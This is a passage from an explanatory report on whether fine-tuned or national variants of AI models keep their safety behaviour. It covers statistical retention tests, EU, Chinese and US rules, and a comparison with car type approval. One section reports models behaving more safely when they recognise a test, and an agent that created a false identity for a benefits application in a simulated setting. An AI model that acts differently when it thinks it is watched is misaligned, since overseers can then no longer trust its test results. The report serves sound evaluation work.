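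The questions were harmless requests for the meaning of words such as *hassa* ("now"), *khosh* ("good") and *chaykhana* ("tea house"). Each time, Anthropic's service returned no text and labelled the refusal "cyber", the category for hacking and similar misuse. Across the whole benchmark, the model refused the same seven items in three separate runs, so the refusals were not random. None of the other 26 models, four of them also from Anthropic, refused anything.

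Alseelawi and Aljumaily blame the unanswered questions on safety training that did not cover the dialect. A serving filter is at least as likely a cause, because the model produced no text at all for them and did very well on the Iraqi questions it answered. Either way, the user gets no answer, and a developer who tested only the weights might never see the problem.

With only 50 questions, the true refusal rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 6 and 24 per cent. The standard Arabic track had only 20 comprehension questions, and they were different questions, so the comparison does not prove that dialect was the cause. Asking the same questions in both forms of Arabic would be a better test. Mizan also has 50 safety items, but people had not finished grading the answers when Alseelawi and Aljumaily published their results.

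### How much worsening a test can rule out

Even with perfect prompts and graders, a test uses only a sample of the requests users might make. A non-inferiority test accounts for this. The tester first chooses a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest acceptable drop in safety. The variant passes only if the results make a drop that large unlikely.

Suppose each version receives 440 harmful requests, as in the multilingual fine-tuning experiment. The original complies with 22 of them, or 5 per cent, and so does the variant. The observed worsening is zero, but another 440 requests might have given a different answer. The tester therefore calculates the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound, roughly the largest true worsening that still fits the results:

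upper bound = (*q* − *p*) + 1.645 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*]

Here *p* is the original's harmful compliance rate, *q* is the variant's, and *n* is the number of requests per version. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the difference. It is about 1.47 points here, and 1.645 times that is 2.4 points. With a factor of 1.645, a variant that is truly worse by exactly the margin will pass only about one time in twenty.

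| Original complies with | Variant complies with | Observed worsening (points) | Upper bound (points) | 3-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 of 440 | 22 of 440 | 0 | 2.4 | Pass | Fail |
| 22 of 440 | 31 of 440 | 2.0 | 4.7 | Fail | Fail |
| 295 of 5,900 | 295 of 5,900 | 0 | 0.7 | Pass | Pass |

The second row shows why the usual significance test is unsuitable. If the two versions were equally safe, a gap at least as large as that between 22 and 31 would still occur by chance about one time in five. A developer could therefore truthfully report "no significant difference" even though the variant had complied with 41 per cent more harmful requests. In a non-inferiority test, the variant fails if there is too little evidence.

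The third row shows the price of a strict margin. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing a variant that has not changed at all, the tester needs about

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.645 + 0.84)² / *m*²

requests per version, where *m* is the margin and 0.84 is the figure that corresponds to 80 per cent. With *p* at 5 per cent, a 1-point margin requires about 5,900 requests and a 3-point margin about 650. With only 440, an unchanged variant would fail the 3-point test about a third of the time. Agent tests are further from what is needed. If two versions each passed 46 per cent of 156 tasks, the average for the stronger agent in the joint exercise, the tester could not rule out a worsening of 9 points.

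The size of the margin is a matter of judgement and cannot be worked out from statistics alone. If the original model complies with 5 per cent of harmful requests, a margin of three percentage points would allow a variant to comply with 8 per cent, an increase of more than half. For requests for help with weapons capable of mass casualties, almost any increase would be too much, but a test with a modest number of requests cannot rule out a small one. A variant that complies with none of 440 such requests could still have a true compliance rate of 0.7 per cent. Over-refusal needs its own margin and calculation.

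The formula assumes that the requests are independent, but they usually are not. The 440 requests in that experiment cover 44 topics, with ten requests on each, and a model that complies with one request about forgery is more likely to comply with the next. If answers within a topic had a correlation of just 0.1, the 440 requests would give as much information as about 230 independent ones. The bound in the first row would rise from 2.4 to 3.3 points, so the variant would fail the 3-point margin. Translating the same requests into five more languages would bring the total to 2,640, but these would not be independent either.

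A paired test gives both versions the same requests, so only the requests on which they differ provide evidence of a change. Suppose each version complies with 22 of 440 requests and 16 of these are the same, so each complies with six that the other refuses. The standard error is then √12/440, or 0.8 points, and the bound falls from 2.4 to 1.3 points. If the two versions behave alike, a paired test therefore needs far fewer requests than an unpaired one.

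Testing many variants makes mistakes more likely. If ten national variants were each worse by exactly the margin, at least one would have a 40 per cent chance of passing, assuming the results are independent. The tester can reduce this risk by demanding stronger evidence for each variant, for instance by allowing a 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly passing it instead of 5 per cent, but this raises the bound in the first row to 3.8 points. Testing many variants also makes it more likely that a good one will fail. If each of ten unchanged variants has an 80 per cent chance of passing, all ten will pass only about 11 per cent of the time. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, a study of four models in six languages. They used a paired test that counts only the prompts whose result changed, and applied a stricter threshold to account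 for the many comparisons.

### Unstable scores and lost ability

These calculations account for chance in the choice of requests, but not in training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance events such as the order of the examples. After four passes through the data, one version complied with 73 per cent of 440 harmful requests and another with 82 per cent. Part of the gap came from randomness in the answers, because even a single model's score changed when the researchers repeated the test. Scores generally changed more in fine-tuned models than in the originals.

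That was a very small model that had lost most of its refusals, and a frontier model may be steadier. Still, a developer should test the exact version it plans to release several times. If it trains five versions and picks the one with the best score, some of that score is probably luck, and the developer can measure how much only by testing that version on new requests.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at answering any request, which a grader may mistake for a change in safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on several tasks and then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen model often answered these requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, labelled many of these single-letter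 answers unsafe. The choice of grader also mattered for coherent answers. For models trained on general instructions, Llama Guard's harmfulness scores did not match the compliance rates a second grader measured.

A variant can also seem safe because it has become less capable. In the joint multilingual exercise, testers told the model in French to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed moon landing. The model agreed but wrongly decoded it as a question about the world's largest country. Graders could accept the answer only because the model had failed to understand the request.

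One remedy is to pair each harmful task with a harmless one that needs the same skills. If the variant refuses to write a phishing email and still writes a good business email, it has probably kept its refusal. If it can no longer write either, a low harmful compliance rate is weak evidence of safety.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Garg and colleagues measured this in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and English by putting a short note before each of 199 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. Compared with no note, a note telling the model it was in a scored safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by an average of 14.4 points in the Indian languages and by 10.6 points in English. A note stating only that the company logged responses to improve its service raised refusals by 2.5 points across all six languages.

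The explicit note also raised refusals in the Indian languages to the same level as in English. A tester whose prompts were obviously tests could therefore conclude that a model was equally safe in all these languages, even though ordinary users would get weaker protection in some of them. The note increased refusals of harmless requests in the Indian languages too, from 6.9 to 11.3 per cent. One of the four models, Sarvam-M, counts as a regional variant because it is an Indian adaptation of a model from the French company Mistral, but Garg and colleagues did not test the original Mistral model.

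Telling a model that it is being tested is different from letting it work that out. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), a model refused 63.3 per cent of the time when it had mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test, and 36.3 per cent of the time when it had not. The suspicion may not have caused the refusals, because a crude, obviously harmful request could prompt both. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

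Much of the distortion would cancel out of the comparison if the original and the variant recognised tests equally often and reacted in the same way, but this can't be assumed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test far less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the same scenarios. A similar difference between an original and its variant could make the one that raises the possibility more often look safer. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike the cars that manufacturers deliberately built to recognise emissions tests.

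Testers can use realistic prompts and tools to make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. In the agent exercise, some models noticed that their surroundings were simulated. One created a false identity for a social security application and then advised using "such simulations responsibly". Testers can also run the same requests with and without a note announcing the test. If the note changes the variant's refusals much more than the original model's, their ordinary scores are a poor guide to how the two will compare in use.

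## When the law treats a variant as a new model

No major jurisdiction appears to require a retention test by name, but the law does determine who is responsible for a variant and which changes create new duties. When a company modifies another company's model, the European Union looks mainly at how much computing power the change used. China looks at the service offered to the public, and California leaves much of the decision to the developer.

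### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication), the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced capabilities. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model's weights.

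These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act covers only models on the EU market. It probably wouldn't cover an Emirati ChatGPT that OpenAI offered only in the UAE, but it does cover the model behind the Estonian student app.

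### Who makes the change

The Act does not specify when a modified model becomes a new one, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, though they do not bind the courts.

If the original developer makes the variant, or another company makes it on the developer's behalf, the Commission regards it as the same model, however much training the change involves. The law firm Orrick reads the text the same way in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The developer's existing duties extend to the variant, so the developer must keep the documentation current and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply,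 and the Commission applies this deadline to the model's whole lifecycle. A national version that a developer makes today from such a model would therefore seem to get the same extra time.

If another company modifies the model on its own account, it becomes a provider only when the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

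It can be unclear who has modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the customer chooses the training examples but the developer keeps the weights. The Commission judges such cases individually and treats control of the weights as an important factor. A ministry that tuned a model this way might not count as the modifier.

A modifier that crosses the threshold can reuse the original's paperwork and has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model does too, and the modifier must meet all the duties for such models.

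### A worked example

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a Greek company then tunes it on local material with 10²² operations. The threshold is a third of the original computing, or 10²⁵ operations. The company used one-thousandth of that, so it does not become a provider. If it didn't know the original figure, the fallback threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, still roughly 330 times what it used.

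Even 10²² operations is a lot of tuning. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 10²² operations would train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 17 billion tokens of text. The next table applies the same rule of thumb to other changes, assuming 200 tokens per question-and-answer pair.

| Change by another company | Operations | Share of original training | Above the threshold? |
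|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | 0 | 0 | No |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | Less than a millionth of 1 per cent | No |
| Regional tuning on 17 billion tokens | 10²² | 0.03 per cent | No |
| Continued pretraining on 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²³ | 2 per cent | No |
| Continued pretraining on 17 trillion tokens | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | 34 per cent | Yes |

The amount in the last row is about as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3 from scratch, across all languages. Few languages have nearly that much text, so a company adapting a frontier model to one country will almost never reach the threshold. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach it and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

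This leaves a gap, because the Greek company has no duties as a model provider and the original developer did not make the change. The developer may have tested whether its safeguards survive a deliberate fine-tuning attack, but that is different from fine-tuning on ordinary Greek examples. If the company builds a product on the tuned model, it can have separate duties as the provider of an AI system, but these are strict only for uses the Act classes as high-risk.

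### The Code of Practice and "similarly safe" models

The original developer's duties are more demanding, at least if it has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's rules for systemic risk are in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose drafters expected it to concern only about 5 to 15 companies. The developer must send the AI Office a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable. If later training materially changes the model's capabilities or propensities (how it tends to behave) and so undermines that explanation, the developer must reassess the risks and update the report before releasing the changed version. It can reuse parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

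A developer has less to do if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. For this comparison, a fine-tuned version counts separately from its original, so a regional variant could qualify. The older model must meet several conditions before it can serve as the reference:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through a full risk assessment and the AI Office has its report.
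- The developer knows enough about its design, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- The developer has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference, separately for each systemic risk. It must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. The new model must score no higher on short tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. No known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards may foreseeably make the risk materially greater. The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, such as measurement error.

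If the model qualifies, the developer can skip the independent evaluation. It also does not have to give outside evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies on every risk, the developer can skip the six-monthly updates too. The developer must still justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

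The clause suits models that differ in size better than it suits regional variants. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the clause using Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, which differ in size. If Opus is safe and the smaller Sonnet has similar safeguards, there is good reason to think that Sonnet is safe too, because it can do less. A regional variant usually has much the same abilities as the original model, but its safeguards may be weaker. The clause requires scores only for abilities, which can stay the same even if the variant refuses fewer harmful requests. A developer that never tested the variant's refusals in the local language would have no "known" difference to report.

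The developer would struggle, though, to argue that a loss of refusals was unforeseeable, now that several teams have published experiments showing it. A strict reading of the clause would therefore require evidence about refusals before a fine-tuned variant could qualify. The text does not specify how much evidence is needed or which languages it must cover.

The date condition is also loose. GPT-4o was on the market well before July 2025, so it could serve as a reference without a full assessment under the Code if it met the other conditions. Yet an automated attacker overcame most of its refusals in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

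The Code is mainly about catastrophic or very large harms. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, large cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation could be relevant to a variant tuned to promote a government's views. But a variant that refused to explain what to do about a poisoning might satisfy the Code despite having lost a core safety property.

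### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and came into force on 27 July, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The Omnibus does not appear to have changed the treatment of modified models. The one-third threshold is in the Commission's guidelines rather than the Act, so the Commission can revise it without new legislation.

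The omnibus does delay duties for some products built on these models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for many high-risk systems will begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Until then, a company that lightly tunes a model to mark school exams, for example, will have neither a model provider's duties nor the Act's main duties for a high-risk system.

It also clarified who supervises a variant. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, the AI Office alone is generally responsible when the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the system built on it. A national ChatGPT from OpenAI would therefore have one main supervisor under the Act. If a ministry built its own service on OpenAI's model, the AI Office would supervise the model and national authorities would usually supervise the service.

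### China's rules for public services

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. The company offering the service is responsible for the content, even if someone else trained the model. The Measures don't cover tools that a company uses only internally. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include general chatbots, need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities.

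For the assessment, Chinese technical guidance from February 2024 says the company must test its model on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it ought to answer. After an important update, the company must assess the model again, however little computing the update took. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025.

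Passing is limited evidence about the core safety properties, because most of the 31 risks in the guidance concern political content, discrimination, business ethics and personal rights. Some of the required refusals are the political ones Liu and colleagues measured. The limit on over-refusal may also do little to protect harmless political requests, because the company writes the questions.

The 2024 guidance also required anyone building a public service on another company's model to use one that had already been filed, and no American frontier model appears to have been filed. It is unclear whether the newer standard keeps this requirement. The authorities can also have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. These restrictions help explain why Apple turned to Alibaba for AI on iPhones sold in China.

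A company that connects its app to a filed model without changing it can generally use a simpler local registration, which relies on the original filing, but one that fine-tunes the model for a public service generally needs its own filing. Under the EU guidelines, the same light tuning would not give that company any new duties as a model provider.

### California, New York and federal law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. The model in the worked example, at 3 × 10²⁵, would be too small. The duties fall on the company that trained the model. Another company that uses 10²² operations to fine-tune a covered model doesn't become a frontier developer, because it hasn't itself used enough computing.

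A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must list the languages the model supports. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the developer must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

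SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to report. A developer could sensibly choose a rule based on the model's behaviour, such as whether its compliance with harmful requests rises by a set amount in any supported language, but it could also choose a rule that almost no regional variant would meet. The law is not limited to models released to customers in California, so it might cover a version that a Californian company made for a foreign government, but no court appears to have considered this.

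New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators revised it to follow California's law closely, so it is also aimed at the original developer rather than companies that make small changes to a model. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

Neither Congress nor the courts appear to have overridden either statute as of December 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order itself cannot repeal those laws.

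### Counting computing or testing behaviour

The best argument for a computing threshold is that a company can apply it before it starts training. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability, but notes that companies can estimate it fairly easily and accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. Under a behavioural threshold, a company would be unsure of its legal position until it had trained and tested the model. That position could then depend on the choice of test questions, the grader or a random seed. Some companies would also prefer not to test if a bad result brought heavy new duties.

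Many companies fine-tune models, mostly for narrow purposes such as sorting invoices. Requiring each company to evaluate systemic risk would be expensive and prevent little harm.

The threshold is poorly suited to this purpose because it measures computing. Computing is a reasonable guide to whether a modified model can do more, since major new abilities usually take a lot of training. But removing refusals takes very little, as the experiments with 1,000 harmless examples showed. The Commission justifies its threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. The direction of the change was also hard to predict in those experiments, though they used a tiny fraction of the computing.

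The Commission's underlying test is whether the modification has significantly changed the model, including its systemic risk. The amount of computing used is only an indicator of that. The Commission could therefore argue that a model that stopped refusing harmful requests after light tuning was a new one. The modifier would then take on every duty for a model with systemic risk, which seems excessive if it had only tuned a chatbot to improve its Greek.

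It would be more proportionate to use the threshold only to decide who takes on a provider's full duties, and to require a short retention test from anyone who changes the weights of a systemic-risk model and offers it to the public. The original developer could supply the test requests and its own model's results, so the modifier would only have to test the variant. The test would need local-language questions and human graders, which some small companies would struggle to find. It would also have to cover system prompts and filters if regulators wanted to catch changes that involve no training.

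## How one approval covers a family of cars in many countries

A car maker may sell one hatchback with several engines and bodies in dozens of countries, and nobody tests every combination. In Europe, Japan and many other places, regulators approve the design, a process called type approval, while makers in the United States certify their own cars. The industry uses the word "homologation" for getting a vehicle accepted in a market by either route.

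### A type, its variants and its versions

*Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) sets the approval procedure for cars in the EU and defines how they form a family. Cars of one type come from the same manufacturer and share the same essential body structure. Within a type, cars of one variant also share features such as the number of side doors, kind of engine, cylinder layout and number of driven axles. Within a variant, cars of one version also share features such as maximum laden weight, power, fuel, number of seats and emission level.

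A five-door petrol hatchback with a three-cylinder engine and front-wheel drive is one variant. If the maker offers the engine at two power levels, that variant has two versions. An electric hatchback with the same body is another variant, and so is a petrol one with four-wheel drive. An estate car can belong to the same type if the maker provides evidence that it shares the hatchback's floor and the structure in front of the windscreen.

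Nearly all these criteria are physical. The lists for passenger cars do not include software or which side the steering wheel is on. A car for France and one for Ireland can therefore belong to the same version, even though their headlamps dip to opposite sides.

### From application to certificate

The maker applies to one authority in a member state of its choice. If that authority refuses the type or later withdraws its approval, the maker cannot apply for approval of the same type elsewhere in the EU. The same rule applies if the maker withdraws its application, so it cannot avoid difficult questions by switching to another authority. The application includes drawings, data and a full description of the type, and the authority can demand access to the car's software and algorithms.

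The European Union's requirements cover more than 100 subjects, from seat belts and pedestrian protection to noise and cyberattacks, although some apply only to buses, lorries or spare parts. A carmaker can collect separate approvals for systems such as the brakes and the lights, then combine them into an approval of the whole car. Alternatively, an authority can assess everything at once.

A technical service, a laboratory or inspection body designated by the authority, usually carries out the tests. It may use its own facilities or supervise tests at the maker's site. For some requirements, the maker's own test department can run the tests if it is accredited and separate from the people who design and build the cars.

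Many of the tests come from UN Regulations, common technical rules that countries adopt under a 1958 treaty. The treaty's schedules (*Overeenkomst betreffende de vaststelling van geharmoniseerde technische reglementen van de Verenigde Naties*, 1958) allow a few cars to represent a whole type. For each test, the authority selects the variant or version likely to do worst and records its reasons.

For the hatchback's brakes, the worst case might be the electric variant, because its battery makes it the heaviest. If the heaviest car stops within the permitted distance, the lighter ones should too. But the electric car has no exhaust, so the emissions test needs a petrol car, and the noise test might need the most powerful petrol version. With the authority's agreement, the maker can also present a test car that combines unfavourable features never sold together. Worst-case selection saves a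 lot of testing, but it relies on engineers knowing which features make a result worse. If they misjudge this, they may not test the version that would fail.

Before approving the type, the authority checks the test results and the maker's arrangements for controlling production. It must refuse approval if the car presents a serious risk to safety, even if it meets every technical requirement. Once the authority grants approval, other member states generally have to let the car onto their markets. The maker issues a certificate of conformity for each car, declaring that it matches the approved type.

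### Checking the cars that leave the factory

A maker could prepare its test cars with more care than the thousands it builds afterwards. Checks known as conformity of production are meant to catch this. Before granting approval, the authority assesses how the factory controls quality and agrees with the maker on a plan for regular tests. It can accept a certificate under ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, as evidence that the factory's procedures are sound.

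After granting an approval, an authority remains responsible for checking production, even if the factory is in another country. Under the United Nations schedules, an inspector can examine the maker's test records, pick samples at random, and send cars to a technical service if the maker's own testing looks unreliable. EU law requires checks or tests at least once every three years, except where a regulation sets its own schedule.

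In a three-year gap, a factory can build several hundred thousand cars of a popular model. During that time, the system depends mostly on the maker to test its own cars and keep honest records. If cars no longer match the approved type, the authority must either make sure the maker corrects production or withdraw the approval.

### Revisions, extensions and new approvals

When the maker changes anything recorded in the approval file, it must tell the authority, which decides how to handle the change. A revision updates the file without new tests. An extension adds to the existing approval, usually because the change requires some tests or alters details on the certificate. If an extension cannot cover the change, the maker must apply for a new approval.

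The next table applies the European Union definitions to the hatchback.

| Change | Place in the family | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected drawing of a bracket | Same version | Revision, with no new tests |
| More powerful engine with the same layout | New version | Extension, with tests of matters such as noise and emissions |
| Diesel engine in place of petrol | New variant | Extension, with more tests |
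| Estate body on the same floor and front structure | New variant | Extension, with tests of whatever the new body affects |
| New floor and body structure | New type | New approval |

A manufacturer can usually add a diesel hatchback to the existing approval, but not a hatchback with a redesigned body structure, even if it keeps the same name and engine. The authority does not have to repeat every test for the diesel. For example, the old test results for the seats still apply because the seats have not changed, but a heavier engine may affect braking and crash performance.

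A change in the law can also make an extension necessary, even if the car stays the same. The approval lapses if a new requirement becomes compulsory for cars already in production and the maker cannot show that its type complies. A fault in one variant can invalidate the approval for that variant alone. Seven years after the last update to a passenger car type's file, the authority must also check that the type still complies with the law, but it does not have to repeat the tests.

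### When another company converts the car

Some companies buy finished cars and alter them, for example to carry a passenger in a wheelchair. EU law treats this as a further stage of manufacture. A company that modifies an approved system becomes responsible for the modified system's approval and production. The original maker must tell later companies about any of its own changes that might affect their approvals.

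The European Union rules for wheelchair-accessible cars specify which earlier test results still count after the conversion. The converter can lengthen the exhaust without a new noise test if the pressure in it stays similar, and without a new emissions test if the emission controls are unaffected. If the work affects the mountings for child seats, the converter must either test them again or make them unusable and remove their labels. A change likely to affect stability control requires evidence from driving tests, such as rapid double lane changes at 80 kilometres an hour.

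These rules spare small firms from repeating every test on a car they have altered in only a few places. But some of the substitute checks are much weaker than the tests they replace. Instead of a frontal crash test, a firm can measure how much the body twists under load and check that the doors still open when the car is fully laden. The rules allow the body's stiffness to differ from the original's by as much as 75 per cent.

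### The 1958 Agreement

EU approval covers only the EU. A wider group of countries recognizes approvals under the 1958 Agreement, which the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers. The agreement began as a European arrangement, but a 1995 revision allowed countries such as Japan, Australia and South Africa to join. According to UNECE's guide to the system, *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), the agreement had 56 parties and 149 UN Regulations. UNECE has added more regulations since.

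Under the revised treaty text (United Nations, 2016), a country that joins can decline any or all of the regulations. It can later start applying one 60 days after giving notice, and it can stop applying one after a year's notice. A new regulation needs four-fifths of the votes cast, and it fails if more than a fifth of the parties then object within six months. The EU casts the votes of all its member states, so it can block a new regulation by itself.

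If the Netherlands approves a seat belt under UN Regulation No. 16, every other country that applies that regulation must accept the approval without "any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". Countries that belong to the Agreement choose which regulations to apply, and one that does not apply Regulation 16 can still demand its own tests.

A country that applies a UN regulation can keep its own rule on the subject, as long as it accepts a valid UN approval as sufficient. OICA's *The 58 Agreement* (2015), a guide from the international association of car makers, explains that the country can also accept parts built to another standard, such as an American one, or set no requirement at all. Countries that certify cars differently at home can therefore join too.

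Mutual recognition here depends on a shared rule. A country that accepts a seat belt approved by the Netherlands has agreed to the same strength requirements and test methods, so it need not think well of Dutch regulation in general. The approval number identifies the rule. In `E4*58R00/00*0004*02`, an example from the treaty's schedules, E4 stands for the Netherlands and 58R00/00 for the original text of UN Regulation No. 58. The 0004 marks the fourth approval under it, and 02 marks that approval's second extension.

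The accepting country still needs some trust, because it normally did not watch the test. The treaty supports that trust by setting common standards for technical services and factory checks. A country can also ask to see the information behind another authority's decision. When a regulation is unclear on an important point, the authority handling the application must consult the others and give them 14 days to reply before granting approval.

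### When an approved product turns out to be faulty

A country that finds a product failing the rules must tell the authority that approved it. That authority must get the fault corrected and, if the fault breaches a technical requirement, inform all the other parties. Meanwhile, any country can ban the sale and use of the product on its territory after considering the effect on matters such as safety and pollution.

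The United Nations text allows three months to correct a technical fault, and up to three more if no country applying the regulation objects. If the fault is still not corrected, the approving authority must withdraw the approval, at least temporarily. The limit for paperwork faults and weak production controls is six months.

This lets a country protect its own roads quickly, but only the authority that gave the approval can cancel it. If that authority denies that anything is wrong, the others can keep their bans and bring the dispute to the UNECE working parties, which could take a long time. The EU has a stronger mechanism. When one member state restricts a dangerous car and nobody objects within a month, the others must take similar measures. If somebody objects, the European Commission decides for the whole EU. The Commission can also order corrections after its own tests.

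### Older rules and new technology

UNECE often tightens its regulations, and some countries are not ready to require the newest version. The treaty's latest revision lets authorities grant approvals under older versions of a regulation too. Every country applying the regulation must accept approvals under the latest version. These countries may also accept approvals under older versions, but usually do not have to unless the amended regulation sets a transition period.

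If a braking regulation has moved from version 3 to version 4 and the transition period has ended, a maker with a version 3 approval can sell in countries that still accept it, but stricter countries can refuse the car. With a version 4 approval, the maker can sell in both. OICA therefore describes full recognition as certain only for the latest version. This keeps less demanding countries in the system without forcing stricter ones to lower their standards, though buyers in the less demanding countries may get cars that meet an older safety standard.

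A regulation may forbid a new technology that its drafters did not foresee. An authority can give a product that uses such technology a provisional approval, valid only in its own territory unless other countries choose to accept it. The authority must then explain to the treaty's committee why the product conflicts with the regulation, and submit test results showing at least an equivalent level of safety and environmental protection.

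The exemption needs four-fifths of the committee's votes, and more than a fifth of the countries applying the regulation can still block it within a month. If it isn't blocked, those countries must accept it unless they have registered disagreement or asked for more time. Any time limit on it must be at least three years. The authority must also promptly propose a change to the regulation, or else withdraw the exemption. The exemption is thus supposed to lead to a rule that every maker can use.

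The EU has a similar procedure, in which the Commission authorises the exemption. Tesla has sought to use it for parts of its driver-assistance software.

### Why whole-vehicle approval is only partly universal

Most UN Regulations cover one subject, such as steering or seat belts. Before 2018, a maker could hold dozens of UN approvals for a car and have none for the whole car. UN Regulation No. 0, which took effect that year for passenger cars, combines approvals under a list of other UN Regulations into one International Whole Vehicle Type Approval. A country that applies Regulation 0 can accept one document in place of many.

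A "universal" approval under Regulation 0 requires the car to meet the latest and strictest requirements on the list, while a limited approval covers a car that meets older or less demanding ones. According to the United Nations text, a country applying Regulation 0 is only obliged to accept approvals at the highest level of its latest version. The country can also accept limited approvals, which may suit a market with older standards.

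Even a universal approval leaves gaps, because countries join Regulation 0 by choice, as they do any other UN Regulation, and the approval covers only the subjects on its list. A country can still apply its own requirements to anything else. A maker with a universal approval may therefore need much less testing in a new market but still need separate evidence on some points before it can sell the car.

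### Software updates and UN Regulation No. 156

The system described so far assumes that a car leaves the factory in its final form. But a maker can now change the braking or steering software of a million cars overnight, long after an authority approved them. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, is meant to ensure that the approval still covers the software after an update. The European Union requires compliance with it for approval.

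The maker must first have a software update management system, meaning documented procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates. An authority or technical service audits these procedures, and the resulting certificate lasts for up to three years. The authority also checks that the vehicle itself can update safely. For example, if an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to the previous software or enter a safe state.

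The regulation also provides for a software identification number for each approved function. It is called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of the relevant UN Regulation. Steering falls under Regulation 79, so the R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to the steering approval, even if it runs on several of the car's computers. The maker keeps a register of the software versions that belong to each number. An inspector can read the number from the car through a standard connection and compare the installed software with the register. If the car does not store these numbers, the maker must declare the software versions to the authority instead.

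Before releasing an update, the maker has to work through several questions and record the answers:

1. Does the update affect any system covered by an approval, or any value recorded in the approval file?
2. Does it add or switch on a function that the car did not have when the authority approved it?
3. Could it affect any other system that the car needs for safe driving?
4. Which cars will receive it, and is it compatible with their hardware and other software?

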